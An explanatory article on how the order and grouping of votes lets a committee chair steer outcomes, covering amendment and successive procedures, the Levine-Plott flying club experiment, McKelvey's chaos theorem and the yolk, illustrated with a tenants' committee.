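# Amendment order, killer amendments and agenda manipulation in committee voting

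## How does a committee vote on amendments, and why can the order matter?

Committees, parliaments and clubs often have to choose one version of a text from more than two. Most do this through a series of majority votes, each with two options, and somebody has to decide the order of the votes. That order can determine the result even when every member votes honestly and nobody's preferences change. Political scientists study this as agenda control or agenda manipulation.

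Suppose a tenants' committee of three must send its landlord a single statement about the courtyard. Version X asks for a playground, version Y for a garden and version Z for a bicycle shed. The first member ranks them X, Y, Z, the second Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y. The agenda is the list of versions, together with the order and grouping in which the members vote on them. Whoever decides the agenda is the agenda setter, in this case the chair. If the committee adopts nothing, the courtyard stays as it is. This outcome is the status quo, which many agendas include as an alternative.

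The first and third members prefer the playground to the garden, the first and second prefer the garden to the shed, and the second and third prefer the shed to the playground. So X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, which is called a majority cycle. Each member's own ranking is consistent, and the cycle appears only when the rankings are combined. The tenants therefore have no Condorcet winner, which is an alternative that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. The term is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician.

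### Two ways through a list

Most legislatures work through such a list in one of two ways. In the amendment procedure, members vote between the first two versions, then between the winner and the third, and so on until one remains. With *m* versions this always takes *m* − 1 votes, and a version that wins one vote can still lose a later one. In the successive procedure, members vote yes or no on one version at a time. The first version to win a majority is chosen and voting stops, so even a long list may need only one vote.

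The result also depends on how people vote. Sincere voters choose the option they like better at each step, ignoring later votes. Sophisticated voters choose the option that leads to the better final result, given how the others will vote later. Apesteguia, Ballester and Masatlioglu (2014), in *A foundation for strategic agenda voting*, describe what a sophisticated voter might do. Under the successive procedure, she may approve an early version she does not much like to stop a worse one from coming up. Under the amendment procedure, she may help a version through one round only because it can defeat a version she fears in the next. In the examples below, everyone votes sincerely.

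Sincere voting is harder to define in the successive procedure, because a "no" is a vote for all the versions still on the list. Usually, a sincere voter is taken to say yes only if she prefers the current version to every later one. Bredereck, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Parliamentary Voting Procedures*, therefore define the winner as the first version that a majority prefers to all later ones. A version can fail this test even if it would beat each later version separately, because a different majority may support it each time, with no single majority preferring it to them all.

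### What the order does to the tenants

Suppose the chair uses the amendment procedure and lists the courtyard versions as X, Y, Z. The playground beats the garden, the shed then beats the playground, and the tenants ask for a bicycle shed. Other orders give other statements:

| Order on the agenda | Winner, amendment procedure | Winner, successive procedure |
|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | Z | Y |
| Y, Z, X | X | Z |
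| Z, X, Y | Y | X |

Under the amendment procedure, the version that enters last always wins, because the first vote has already removed the only version that could beat it. A chair who wants the playground can therefore put it last. Under the successive procedure, the first version always fails because only one member ranks it top, and the next vote is in effect a head-to-head between the other two. With either procedure, any of the three versions can win, depending on the order.

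The order of votes can matter even when the majority's preferences don't form a cycle. When they do form one, no version has a better claim than the others, so one could see little cause for concern in the order merely breaking a kind of tie.

The committee's next statement is about the rent. Version A demands a large cut, B a small cut, and C no cut, only repairs. The first member ranks them A, B, C; the second ranks them C, B, A; and the third ranks them B, A, C. (These rankings come from an example by Bredereck and colleagues, with the letters changed.) B beats A with the votes of the second and third members, and C with the votes of the first and third. B is therefore the Condorcet winner, and it wins under the amendment procedure from any place on the list, because it never loses a vote once it enters.

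Under the successive procedure, the chair can defeat the small cut (B) by putting it to the vote first. Only the third member ranks B above both alternatives. The first still hopes for a large cut (A) and the second for none (C), so B fails by two votes to one. A then beats C, and the tenants demand the large cut, although two of the three members preferred the small one. If the chair starts with A instead, A fails, and B wins because the first member, having lost his favourite, now supports it. B also wins if she starts with C. Of the six possible orders, four lead to B and two to A.

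B loses in the bad orders because it comes up too early to collect second-choice support. Voters whose favourites are still on the list have no reason yet to settle for the compromise. Under the general rule that Bredereck and colleagues give for sincere voters, the Condorcet winner is certain to win only if it stands in one of the last two places. No version ahead of it can pass, because a majority prefers the Condorcet winner, and in the last two places it has at most one rival left to face. Earlier in the order, it may win or lose. Yang (2025), in *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners*, gives a case with four versions and three voters in which the Condorcet winner goes first and loses to the second version.

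An agenda setter therefore has more influence over the outcome under the successive procedure. Yang gives a general result, credited to earlier work by Duncan Black and Nicholas Miller, that any version that can win under some order of the amendment procedure can also win under some order of the successive procedure. The reverse is not true, as A in the rent example shows.

### Which parliaments use which

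According to a table that Apesteguia and colleagues reproduce, the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Sweden, Finland and Switzerland use the amendment procedure. The European Parliament and most of the rest of Europe, including Norway, Poland, Portugal and Greece, use the successive procedure. So does Ireland, although its parliament has British roots. Bredereck and colleagues count 1,030 votes to amend and approve bills in the US Congress that sat in 2011 and 2012.

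The map may not be fully reliable. It is based on a chapter by the political scientist Bjørn Erik Rasch in Döring's *Parliaments and Majority Rule in Western Europe* (1995), which sorted eighteen chambers by their main voting method. Rasch relied on what specialists in each country told him and looked closely at actual votes only for Scandinavia. He warns that parliaments often vote on a bill article by article, which an observer can mistake for the successive procedure.

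The rulebooks also differ in how much they leave to the chair. In Sweden, according to the Riksdag's *Decisions on items of parliamentary business*, members vote on two proposals at a time until one remains, then vote between that one and the committee majority's proposal. Because the committee's text enters last, it wins if majority preferences form a cycle. Under the Swiss Federal Assembly's *Parliament Act*, members vote first between the proposals that differ least from each other and work up to those that differ most. If that doesn't settle the order, they vote first on proposals from individual members, then on those from committee minorities, then on the government's, and finally between the remaining proposal and the committee majority's.

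Norway's rule is looser. The Storting's *Rules of Procedure* (2025) require the President of the parliament to put several proposals to the vote "in a logical order", which the President must announce and the members must accept in advance. Schjøtt-Pedersen (2024), in *Budsjettprosedyrer og mindretallsregjeringer*, an article comparing Norwegian and Swedish budget votes, explains that budget votes usually start with the smallest parties' proposals, move on to those of larger parties, and end with the committee's recommendation. He adds that Swedish members finish by choosing between two proposals, one of which must win, whereas a Norwegian member who dislikes both of the last two can normally insist on a separate yes-or-no vote on each, so every proposal may fail.

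The status quo's place in the voting order matters as much as any other option's. Eight of the eighteen chambers in Rasch's chapter in Döring always vote on it last, as the US Congress does. Under the amendment procedure, this means a new text must beat the status quo in a direct vote. If the status quo comes earlier, a new text can win without facing it directly. Suppose the courtyard already had a playground, so that X was the status quo, and the chair put it first, against the shed. The shed would beat the playground, the garden would beat the shed, and the committee would have chosen a garden that two of its three members like less than the existing playground.

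### Three powers of an agenda setter

People who complain that the chair fixed the agenda may have quite different things in mind, and the remedies differ too.

The chair may also decide which versions get a vote. In the rent example, B wins under the amendment procedure whatever the order, but a chair who can keep B off the list gets A. Yang studies this power by holding the order fixed while a controller adds or removes alternatives. The amendment procedure, which is the more resistant of the two to control of the order, is the more vulnerable to this kind of control. A controller can quickly compute which alternatives to add or remove to make a favourite win. Under the successive procedure the same problem is computationally hard, meaning that no known general method stays fast as the list grows. That gives little protection to a committee with four versions, because its chair can check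 every combination by hand.

A chair may also decide the grouping, meaning which options compete in a single vote. In the first row of the courtyard table, with the list X, Y, Z and the same three voters, the tenants get a shed if the chair pairs the versions off and a garden if she takes them one by one. Splitting a text is another form of grouping. Suppose a statement asks for new lighting and a ban on dogs. The first member wants the lighting enough to accept the ban, the second wants the ban enough to accept the lighting, and the third wants neither. The statement passes by two votes to one as a single text, but each part fails by two votes to one if they are voted on separately. Members of the Swiss Federal Assembly may request such a split whenever a question divides into parts, which takes some of this power away from the chair.

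A chair can gain a lot from choosing the order of votes, even without knowing the members' preferences. Curello and Sinander (2020), in *Agenda-manipulation in ranking*, study a committee that ranks all its alternatives through votes on pairs, with the chair choosing each pair in turn. They prove that a chair who knows nothing about the voters can do as well as one with perfect information, provided members vote the same way on a given pair whenever it comes up. She can place her favourite as high as possible by running the amendment procedure with the alternatives she likes least at the start and her favourite at the end.

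In nearly all of the eighteen parliamentary chambers that Rasch's chapter in Döring covers, the presiding officer proposes the voting order. A majority on the floor can change it in fourteen of the eighteen; the exceptions are France, Ireland, Italy and the United Kingdom. Rasch expects few disputes over the order because officers will avoid proposing one that the floor would overturn. The right to change the order would not help the tenants much with their courtyard, though. Whatever order the chair proposes, two of the three members would prefer the result of some other order, so majority preferences cycle over the orders as they do over the versions.

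### Where the question comes from

Condorcet published his analysis of majority voting in 1785. For a long time afterwards, parliamentary practice developed faster than the theory. Many chambers came to vote on the most far-reaching proposal first and work towards the moderate ones, and Heckscher defended this order in a book published in Copenhagen in 1892. The order makes sense when the versions lie along a scale, as the rent demands do, and each member likes a version less the further it lies from their favourite. The middle member's favourite is then the Condorcet winner, and it wins under either procedure if voting starts from the extremes. Rasch remarks that Heckscher came close to anticipating this result, the median theorem, now named after the Scottish economist Duncan Black.

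According to Apesteguia and colleagues, Black's 1948 article was the first formal treatment of agenda voting. In his 1958 book, *The Theory of Committees and Elections*, Black argued that a motion's chances improve the later it enters the voting. Robin Farquharson's *Theory of Voting* (1969) introduced the distinction between sincere and sophisticated voters. Curello and Sinander trace the literature on agenda manipulation to these two books.

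The question of voting order has recently come up with AI systems, which can now read what the members of a group have written and draft a common statement for them. If the members may then amend the draft, they have several versions to vote on, and somebody has to decide the order of the votes.

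## What did the flying club experiment show?

In the early 1970s, a flying club of about 65 members met to choose a new fleet of planes. Michael Levine, a law professor, and Charles Plott, an economist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), designed the agenda to produce the fleet they wanted. The club followed the agenda and chose that fleet. Members' answers to a questionnaire after the meeting indicated that a different fleet was the Condorcet winner. *Agenda Influence and Its Implications* (Levine and Plott, 1977) describes the meeting and a laboratory test of the same idea. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978) gives a mathematical treatment.

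### Why the club voted on groups of fleets

*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* reports that earlier discussions had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred. The members had strong, conflicting opinions about the remaining fleets and were to decide by majority vote in a single meeting. Comparing 200 fleets two at a time would take 199 votes, too many for one meeting.

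The agenda therefore divided the fleets into groups. Each vote settled one question, such as how many planes to own, and removed every fleet that didn't fit the answer. If each vote halves the list, eight votes are enough to choose one fleet from 200.

The successive procedure is an agenda of this kind in which each vote puts one option in the first group and all the later ones in the second. If every vote splits the remaining options into two separate groups, the number of possible agendas for *m* options is 1 × 3 × 5 × … × (2*m* − 3). That makes 15 agendas for four options, 105 for five and more than 34 million for ten, so whoever writes the questions has a great deal of choice.

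### Three ways to choose between groups

A member who can rank single fleets may still not know which of two groups to vote for, since each may contain fleets she likes and fleets she dislikes. Levine and Plott assume that voters follow one of three rules. Some vote for the group that contains the fleet they like best. Others vote against the group that contains the fleet they like least. The rest vote for the group whose fleets have the higher average value to them.

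The tenants from the previous section can show why the rule matters. Suppose they want to ask their landlord for either a playground or a garden, which could be large or small, and each member scores the four versions out of ten. (The scores are invented for illustration.)

| Member | Large playground | Small playground | Large garden | Small garden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
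| Second | 3 | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Third | 0 | 3 | 6 | 10 |

The small garden beats each of the other versions by two votes to one, so it is the Condorcet winner.

Suppose the chair asks about size first. The second member votes for "large" under any of the three rules, because her favourite version is large, her least favourite is small, and the large versions have the higher average. The third member votes for "small" under any of them. The first member's vote depends on his rule. His favourite is the large playground, so he votes for "large" if he goes by the best option. But his least favourite is the large garden, so he votes for "small" if he wants to avoid the worst. He also votes for "small" if he compares averages, since the small versions average 5.5 and the large ones 5.

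If he votes according to his favourite, "large" wins by two votes to one. The large garden then beats the large playground, also by two to one, and the first member has helped produce the result he likes least. The small garden would have beaten the large garden, but the members never vote on that pair.

If the chair asks about type first, "garden" wins under all three rules, and the small garden then beats the large one. A chair who wants the small garden can therefore get it by asking about type first, without knowing which rule each member follows. To get the large garden, the chair has to ask about size first and hope that the first member votes according to his favourite option.

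That gamble can be a good one in a larger group. Plott and Levine assume that each voter follows a given rule with some probability. Suppose the committee has 21 members, seven with each set of scores. "Large" needs eleven votes and already has seven, so it needs four of the seven members whose vote depends on their rule. If each of those seven has a two-in-three chance of going by his favourite, "large" wins about 83 per cent of the time. If the chance is four in five, it wins about 97 per cent. The designer doesn't have to predict any single voter, but does need a good estimate of that chance. If it is one in three, "large" wins only about 17 per cent of the time.

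The choice of agenda cannot produce every result. If all three tenants vote according to their favourites, nine of the 15 possible agendas lead to the small garden, six lead to the large one, and none leads to a playground.

### What happened at the meeting

The club voted 14 to 6 for seven planes. Thirteen members voted to have two planes of a secondary type, different from the club's main one. The members split 10 to 10 on which type those two should be, and the club's board decided.

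Asking about the number of planes before their types has the same effect as asking the tenants about size first. Members who disagree about the type of the extra planes can still vote together to buy them. Some may then find they helped buy planes they didn't want.

The club's chairman wanted a different fleet and tried three times to change the order of the agenda, but the meeting ruled him out of order each time. This account comes from the economist Charles Holt, who retold the story in 2003 in a passage reprinted by Caltech's magazine Engineering & Science. The club was using a fixed agenda, which the agenda setter announces in full before the first vote and the group then follows. This rule stops a chairman from changing the order to suit himself as the results come in. It also protects any bias that the agenda setter has built in, as it did at this meeting.

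The later questionnaire is the main evidence that the agenda made a difference. If people vote according to their rankings, a Condorcet winner can lose under an agenda like the club's only when a majority rejects a group of options that includes it to keep other options. The small garden loses this way when the tenants vote on size first.

But the experiment had several limitations. Only 20 members, less than a third of the club, voted on the number of planes, so their preferences may not have matched those of the whole membership. Levine and Plott had to reconstruct some preferences from answers that members gave after the decision, when knowing the result may have changed their opinion of it. Because the board ruled on the tie, no majority chose the last feature of the fleet. And nobody could rerun the meeting with a different agenda to see whether the same fleet would win.

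### The laboratory test

Levine and Plott therefore ran laboratory experiments, where they could repeat the decision and change only the agenda. They used groups of 21 people and gave every group the same set of payoffs. Each participant's earnings depended on the option the group chose, so the experimenters knew everyone's preferences without having to infer them from a questionnaire.

The experiment used four agendas, each designed to produce a particular result, and three of them did. The fourth failed after the group held a straw vote, an unofficial show of hands before the real vote.

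A straw vote can upset this kind of agenda because the three rules all describe people who ignore what the others want. Suppose a show of hands before the vote on size reveals that two of the three tenants prefer a garden to a playground. The first member now sees that a vote for "large" is a vote for the large garden, which he scores at zero. He votes for "small" instead, and the tenants end up with the small garden, which he scores at five. He has switched from going by his favourite to sophisticated voting, which later experiments studied in more detail.

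This explanation fits the failure well, but one failed agenda can't prove it. The model gives only probabilities, so the group might have departed from the plan even without the show of hands. The three successes also come from very few groups, but they are better evidence than the club meeting that the agenda itself can change a result, because the payoffs stayed the same from one group to the next.

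Plott and Levine conclude from the experiments that the club's decision "cannot be dismissed as accidental". That is reasonable if it means that the agenda probably contributed to the decision. The experiments show that agendas of this kind can steer a group, which makes it more likely that the club's agenda did so, but they can't show what the club would have chosen without it.

Levine and Plott became more careful over time about how far their result reaches. In an early working paper, *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions* (1975), they called the agenda a major influence on what a group chooses, and systematic enough to model mathematically. Three years later they claimed control only "within a range of circumstances". They added that nobody yet knew the limits of that range, and that their principles for predicting the agenda's influence needed improvement.

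### Disputes about the aftermath

In Holt's version of the story, the club asked Levine and Plott to resign after their article appeared in the *Virginia Law Review*. Plott denied this in a reply that *Engineering & Science* printed alongside Holt's account. He said that the members generally liked the agenda and congratulated Levine on it. He also said that he had never belonged to the club and had only advised Levine, who was a member.

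Plott may have misremembered some details. The 1978 article states that both authors were club members and had preferences about the fleet. Holt was retelling other people's experience, so the question of the resignations remains open.

The two accounts also differ on the survey of members' preferences. Holt says Levine and Plott distributed it before the meeting and used the answers to design the agenda, while Plott remembered it as coming afterwards. The 1977 article reports one survey before the meeting and one after it, so the two men may have been thinking of different surveys. The timing affects what the experiment shows about manipulation. If Levine and Plott relied on the first survey, their success shows what an agenda setter can do with good information about the voters; otherwise, it shows that a rough idea of the members' wishes was enough.

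### Was it fair to the members?

The obvious ethical objection is that the members thought the procedure was neutral, when two people had designed it to get their own way. In his reply to Holt, Plott recalled his answer that no "best" or "fair" decision existed, because the outcome depended on the design of the agenda. He then set out to write fair procedures that would also lead to the fleet Levine liked best.

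This argument has some merit. The club had to vote in some order, and with hundreds of possible fleets, any practical agenda would have favoured some over others. The chairman's order would have been no more neutral than Levine and Plott's. But the argument is weaker if one of the fleets was a Condorcet winner, as the later questionnaire suggests. A majority would then have preferred that fleet to the one the club got, which is at least a reason to call the result worse. The argument also doesn't justify secrecy. Levine and Plott could have told the members what the agenda was likely to produce and let them decide whether to use it.

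Plott returned to the subject forty years later. In *Mechanism Design with Public Goods* (2017), he and Merlob gave groups of ten people fifteen options and tried to steer them towards a chosen target. The organiser can't remove options or bribe anyone, and only partly knows the members' preferences. He divides the members and the options between two subcommittees, appoints the chairs and decides what each subcommittee will recommend if it can't agree on anything else. Each subcommittee picks one option by majority vote, and the full group then votes between the two. This is another way to group the alternatives, but it also divides the voters. It works only if the subcommittees can't communicate, since their members might otherwise coordinate their votes.

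The groups tended to choose the target, and the participants thought the process was fair. Their approval is weak evidence of fairness, because they didn't know what the process was designed to do. Plott and Merlob accept that a group might strongly reject such a design if it understood the purpose and consequences, and they suggest that keeping people unaware of them may be a key to making it work.

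## How far can control of the order move the outcome?

Plott and Levine wrote in 1978 that nobody knew the limits of an agenda's influence, but a theorem published two years earlier suggested that there might be none. In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, McKelvey (1976) proved that when a group decides two or more issues together, an agenda setter can almost always find a series of sincere majority votes that leads from any policy to any other, including policies that every voter likes less than the starting point. The theorem doesn't specify how many votes this takes. Later work on that question found that the setter's power depends heavily on how voters' preferences are distributed.

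### Policies as points on a map

McKelvey used the spatial model of voting, which treats every possible policy as a point. Each voter has a favourite point and prefers policies nearer to it. With a single issue, all the points lie on one line, as the rent demands did, and the middle voter's favourite beats every other policy. With two issues, the points lie on a plane, and each further issue adds a dimension.

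Suppose the three tenants must agree on the building's yearly spending on the garden and on heating. Each budget is a pair of numbers, garden first, in thousands of euros above or below the landlord's standard amounts. Member A wants the standard amounts, (0, 0). Member B wants 6,000 euros more for the garden, (6, 0). Member C wants 3,000 more for the garden and 5,000 more for heating, (3, 5). The status quo is (3, 2).

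Of two budgets, a member prefers the one with the smaller squared distance from their favourite. The present budget is 3 away from A's favourite on the garden and 2 away on heating, so its squared distance from A is 9 + 4 = 13.

This version of the model assumes that a thousand euros too much is as bad as a thousand too little, and that an error on heating is as bad as an equal error on the garden. These are strong assumptions about taste. McKelvey's first theorem relies on them, but his second does not.

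### When no rival can win

Charles Plott, the economist from the flying club, had identified in 1967 the condition under which no rival can beat a policy on such a map. Miller's *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (2014) states it for an odd number of voters with different favourites. The policy must be one voter's favourite, and the other voters must form pairs whose favourites lie on a straight line through the policy, on opposite sides of it.

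If a policy lies directly between two voters, no other policy can be closer to both of them, so any change wins over at most one voter from each such pair. The voter in the middle opposes every change. In a committee of five, a rival policy can therefore get at most two votes.

The tenants would have a stable budget if C wanted (3, 0), halfway between A and B. But if C then asked for 100 euros more for heating, moving to (3, 0.1), the three favourites would no longer lie on a line, and every budget would lose to some other. Saari (1997), in *The generic existence of a core for q-rules*, moves one voter slightly in one of Plott's arrangements, after which a majority prefers a different policy. Simple majority rule with an odd number of voters and two or more issues therefore has a stable point only by coincidence.

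### Three votes to a budget nobody wants

With C back at (3, 5), the tenants have no stable budget. Suppose the chair proposes three new budgets in turn, each against the winner of the previous vote. The table gives the squared distance of each budget from each member's favourite.

| Budget | A | B | C | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2), the status quo | 13 | 13 | 9 | |
| (0.5, 3.5) | 12.5 | 42.5 | 8.5 | A and C |
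| (5, 6) | 61 | 37 | 5 | B and C |
| (5, −5.5) | 55.25 | 31.25 | 114.25 | A and B |

The committee ends up cutting heating by 5,500 euros, although no member wanted any cut. All three are worse off than at the start, even though nobody voted against their own preference at any stage. If the chair now proposed the old budget again, it would win unanimously.

To find these proposals, the chair can draw a line through the favourites of A and C and reflect the present budget across it. The reflection, at about (0.35, 3.59), is as far from A and from C as the present budget is. Any point just short of the reflection is slightly closer to both, so A and C will vote for it. The chair proposes (0.5, 3.5), then does the same with the line through B and C and the line through A and B.

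A chair can also use the order of votes to reach a less absurd outcome. If A chairs the committee and proposes its ideal budget, (0, 0), against the present one, B and C vote it down. But if A first proposes (0.5, 3.5), that passes with C's support, and (0, 0) then passes because B prefers it to (0.5, 3.5). Over the two votes, C's squared distance from its own ideal rises from 9 to 34.

### What McKelvey proved

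The chair can repeat the mirror trick to move the committee as far from the middle as she likes. Whatever the current budget, she can choose a side of the triangle formed by the three favourites so that the budget's reflection lies further out. From (5, −5.5), for instance, A and C would vote for (−7, 2). Once the committee is far enough out, a majority will prefer any budget much closer to the middle, so the chair can propose the one she wanted all along.

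Miller sketches a general proof with the same two stages. It works for any starting policy and any target, so all the policies on the map belong to a single majority cycle. This cycle has infinitely many members, compared with three in the tenants' cycle over a playground, a garden and a bicycle shed.

McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to voters who need not judge policies by distance. The extended result required only that a continuous function could represent each voter's preferences and that no two voters had the same preferences in any small region. McKelvey concluded that under these conditions agendas of two-way votes could lead to virtually any point.

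Norman Schofield's 1978 theorem, which writers often combine with McKelvey's as a single "chaos theorem", addresses the slightly different question of where a group with differentiable preferences can go if policy has to change continuously, without jumps. Miller points out that McKelvey's route depends on jumping. The chair's proposals have to land on the other side of the mirror line, because A and C stop agreeing on the direction of change once the budget reaches the line between them. With two issues, a continuous route stays essentially within the set of policies that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off. For the tenants, this set is the triangle between their three favourites, so a continuous route from (3, 2) could not reach the heating cut.

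Schofield and McKelvey also tried to work out how many issues it takes before a stable point almost never exists. Banks showed in *Singularity theory and core existence in the spatial model* (1995) that their proofs were wrong. Saari then found the exact numbers. If a proposal needs *q* votes out of *n*, a stable point at some voter's favourite position can survive small changes in preferences only when there are at most 2*q* − *n* issues. This limit is one issue for a simple majority of an odd-numbered group, and three for a group of nine that needs six votes.

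Banks's correction does not affect McKelvey's main result, because the error concerned how often a stable point exists, and McKelvey's theorem describes what can happen when none exists.

### What the chair needs

In *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) list the conditions under which an agenda setter would be all-powerful, and note that McKelvey had recognised most of them. The tenants' votes show that some of these conditions are hard to meet.

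The chair has to know everyone's preferences. Suppose A's real favourite were (0.2, 0), only 200 euros from where the chair believes it is. A would then vote against (0.5, 3.5), and the plan would fail at the first vote. A less well-informed chair could leave a margin for error by stopping well short of each reflection, but each vote would then move the outcome less, and she would need more rounds of voting.

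Voters also have to act on tiny differences. The first proposal brings the budget closer to A by about 0.07, or 70 euros, and to C by about 0.08. If members thought such a small change wasn't worth the trouble, they would keep the existing budget. In *Stability induced by no quibbling*, Feld and Grofman study a social norm against quibbling as a possible source of stability in majority voting.

The members must vote sincerely at each step, because C would be unlikely to help pass (0.5, 3.5) if she knew that (0, 0) was coming next. Sincere voting is easiest to defend when the chair reveals one proposal at a time, since the members then know little beyond the two budgets in front of them. But naive voters may not be necessary under real-time agenda control, where the chair chooses each proposal after seeing the last result. In the model of *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022),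 such a chair gets the same outcome whether or not voters look ahead.

Finally, the rules must let the setter make any number of proposals, however different from one another, and must not require a final vote against the status quo. If the tenants had to finish with a vote between the surviving proposal and the old budget, (3, 2) would beat the heating cut by three votes to none.

Given all these conditions, the theorem shows what a setter could do in principle but doesn't estimate how often anyone does it. Its early readers often took a darker view. Fiorina and Shepsle complain in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics* that theorems about chaotic majorities had caused "much mischief" in political theory. Part of the trouble was that the theorem seemed to divide groups into two kinds. If C wants (3, 0), the tenants have a stable budget and no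 agenda can move them from it, but if C wants (3, 0.1), they have no stable budget and the chair can apparently take them anywhere. It would be odd if a 100-euro change in what C wants made such a difference.

### How far one vote can move the outcome

Feld, Grofman and Miller resolved this puzzle by measuring how far a group is from having a stable point. Their measure uses median lines, which have no more than half of the voters on either side. If there is a stable point, every median line passes through it. Otherwise the lines don't all meet at one point, and the smallest circle that touches them all is called the yolk. Its centre is a kind of middle for the group, and its radius, *r*, measures how far the lines are from meeting.

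The yolk limits how far the setter can move policy in a single vote. Suppose the present policy is at a distance *d* from the centre of the yolk, which has radius *r*. In any given direction, the policies that beat it lie between it and its reflection in the median line at right angles to that direction. Every median line touches the yolk, so none can be further from the present policy than the yolk's far edge, at a distance of *d* + *r*. The reflection is therefore at most 2(*d* + *r*) from the present policy. At that maximum, it is on the other side of the yolk, *d* + 2*r* from the centre.

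One vote can therefore move the outcome at most 2*r* further out, and *k* sincere votes can move it to a distance of at most *d* + 2*kr*. If *r* is zero, the setter can't move it outward at all. If *r* is tiny, she can in theory move it anywhere, but only with a huge number of votes.

With three voters, the yolk is the circle that just fits inside the triangle of their favourites. For the tenants, its centre is at about (3, 1.7) and its radius is about 1.7. The present budget is 0.3 from the centre, so the committee can get no further from it than about 3.7 after one vote, 7.1 after two and 10.5 after three. The three budgets in the example lie 3.1, 4.7 and 7.5 from the centre. The heating cut, at 7.5, is beyond the two-vote limit, so no agenda could have reached it in fewer than three votes.

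If C moves to (3, 0.1), the triangle becomes almost flat and the radius of the yolk drops to about 0.05. Starting from (3, 0), the chair would need at least 75 votes to get 7.5 away from the centre. So the 100 euros hardly matter in practice, and the sudden jump from order to chaos disappears.

These limits protect the tenants less well against a chair with modest aims. All three members' favourites lie within 3.5 of the centre, inside the limit for a single vote. A's plan takes two votes, but if the yolk were smaller, with *r* at 0.1 and everything else the same, a setter whose favourite lay as far out as A's would need at least 16 votes to reach it.

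Feld and colleagues prove that a setter can get any policy closer to the centre than the status quo in at most two votes, whatever the size of the yolk. So when the status quo is extreme, she can choose which of many moderate policies replaces it, though she can't easily make the result more extreme.

The formula *d* + 2*kr* can also overstate how far the setter can move the outcome, because it uses only the position and size of the yolk. Feld and colleagues give the example of three voters at the corners of an equilateral triangle, with the status quo at the centre. The formula implies that two votes might be enough to reach a point slightly less than 4*r* away, but it takes at least three.

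### Why small steps matter

The setter can get near the limit only by making the group swing back and forth across the map. The tenants' budget moves by 2.9 in the first vote, 5.1 in the second and 11.5 in the third, when spending on heating goes from 6,000 euros above the standard amount to 5,500 below it. That third move takes the budget only 2.7 further from the centre. A real committee would probably question such swings.

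Some groups have a rule or custom that a new proposal can't differ too much from the current one. Feld and colleagues calculate the effect for a yolk of radius 1 when each proposal must be within 6 of the last. Some of their figures are below, next to the limit without such a rule.

| Distance from the centre before the vote | Furthest possible after one vote, any step allowed | Furthest possible after one vote, steps of 6 at most |
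|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 7 | 6.08 |
| 10 | 12 | 10.58 |
| 15 | 17 | 15.40 |
| 30 | 32 | 30.20 |

The rule makes no difference near the centre. At a distance of 30, it cuts the possible gain from 2 to 0.2, because nearly all the nearby policies that could win are closer to the centre.

One vote can increase the square of the distance by at most twice the radius of the yolk times the length of the step, which here is 2 × 1 × 6 = 12. Going from a distance of 2 to 30 therefore takes at least 75 votes, compared with 14 if the setter can make steps of any length. If the tenants allowed no step longer than 3, their chair would need at least six votes to get as far out as the heating cut. Feld and colleagues suspect that with two issues a rule of this kind eventually stops all outward movement, but they didn't try to prove it.

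### Is the yolk usually small?

The smaller a group's yolk is compared with the spread of its members' favourites, the more these limits protect the group. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1988), in *Centripetal forces in spatial voting*, argue that the yolk will be small under many plausible conditions, as the economist Gordon Tullock had guessed in 1967. Their 1989 article gives some reasons. The yolk always lies within the set of policies that can't be changed to benefit one member without hurting another. It contains at most a very small share of the voters' favourites unless the rest are oddly distributed. It is unlikely to grow, and will probably shrink, as more voters join.

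Tovey (1990), in *The Almost Surely Shrinking Yolk*, worked out when the yolk shrinks to nothing as more voters are drawn at random from a large population. It does so if the population has a true centre, meaning a point where any line that misses it has less than half of the population on the side away from the point. Populations spread evenly over a square or a disc have such a centre, as do those that follow a bell curve in every direction. Most populations without one keep a yolk of some size, however many voters are drawn.

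Tovey's simplest example of a population without a centre is three equal camps at the corners of a triangle. Suppose the tenants' building had 300 residents, with 100 each at A's, B's and C's favourites. The yolk would be as large as before, and the chair could use the same three proposals and win each vote by 200 to 100. Having members spread around a common middle therefore protects a large group, but size alone does not help if the members form three blocs, none of which has a majority.

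Tovey thought chaos could still be a worry despite his theorem. Many real decisions are made by committees too small for the theorem to apply, and he also cites a triangular pattern of opinion in the US Congress of the 1960s. Even for voters spread evenly over a square with sides of length 1, his formula gives no useful answer for a group of 100. For 600 voters, it gives a chance of less than 0.000064 that the yolk's radius exceeds 0.2, but a yolk of that radius would still be two-fifths as wide as the square. He recommends using the yolk's radius to measure how unstable a particular group might be.

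The yolk is hard to measure because a group has infinitely many median lines. In 1986 McKelvey proposed a shortcut that, with two issues, checks only the median lines through two voters' favourites. Stone and Tovey later showed that these lines are not always enough. Hu and Bailey (2024) found that with two issues and an odd number of voters, the true radius is at most twice the shortcut's answer, although the centre may be in quite a different place. They also found that with an even number of voters, or with three or more issues, the shortcut can make a large yolk appear arbitrarily small. Anyone who used it to check whether a committee was safe from manipulation by its chair could be badly misled.

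Researchers still use the yolk to summarise what a group is likely to decide. *Disenfranchisement in Spatial Voting Games* (2026), for example, takes the yolk's centre as the predicted outcome of majority voting. This seems reasonable when the yolk is small. For the three tenants, the predicted budget would be about (3, 1.7), but a chair who preferred (0, 0) could avoid it with two votes.

### Committees with an even number of members

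Most of these results assume an odd number of voters. In a committee with an even number, a policy can be stable without being a Condorcet winner, because it can tie with some rivals.

Suppose four members' favourite policies are at the corners of a square: (0, 0), (6, 0), (6, 6) and (0, 6). A proposal needs three votes to pass, and none can get three votes against the policy in the middle, (3, 3). But if the status quo is (3, 1), the middle can't replace it directly, because the two members at the bottom of the square prefer (3, 1) and the two at the top prefer (3, 3).

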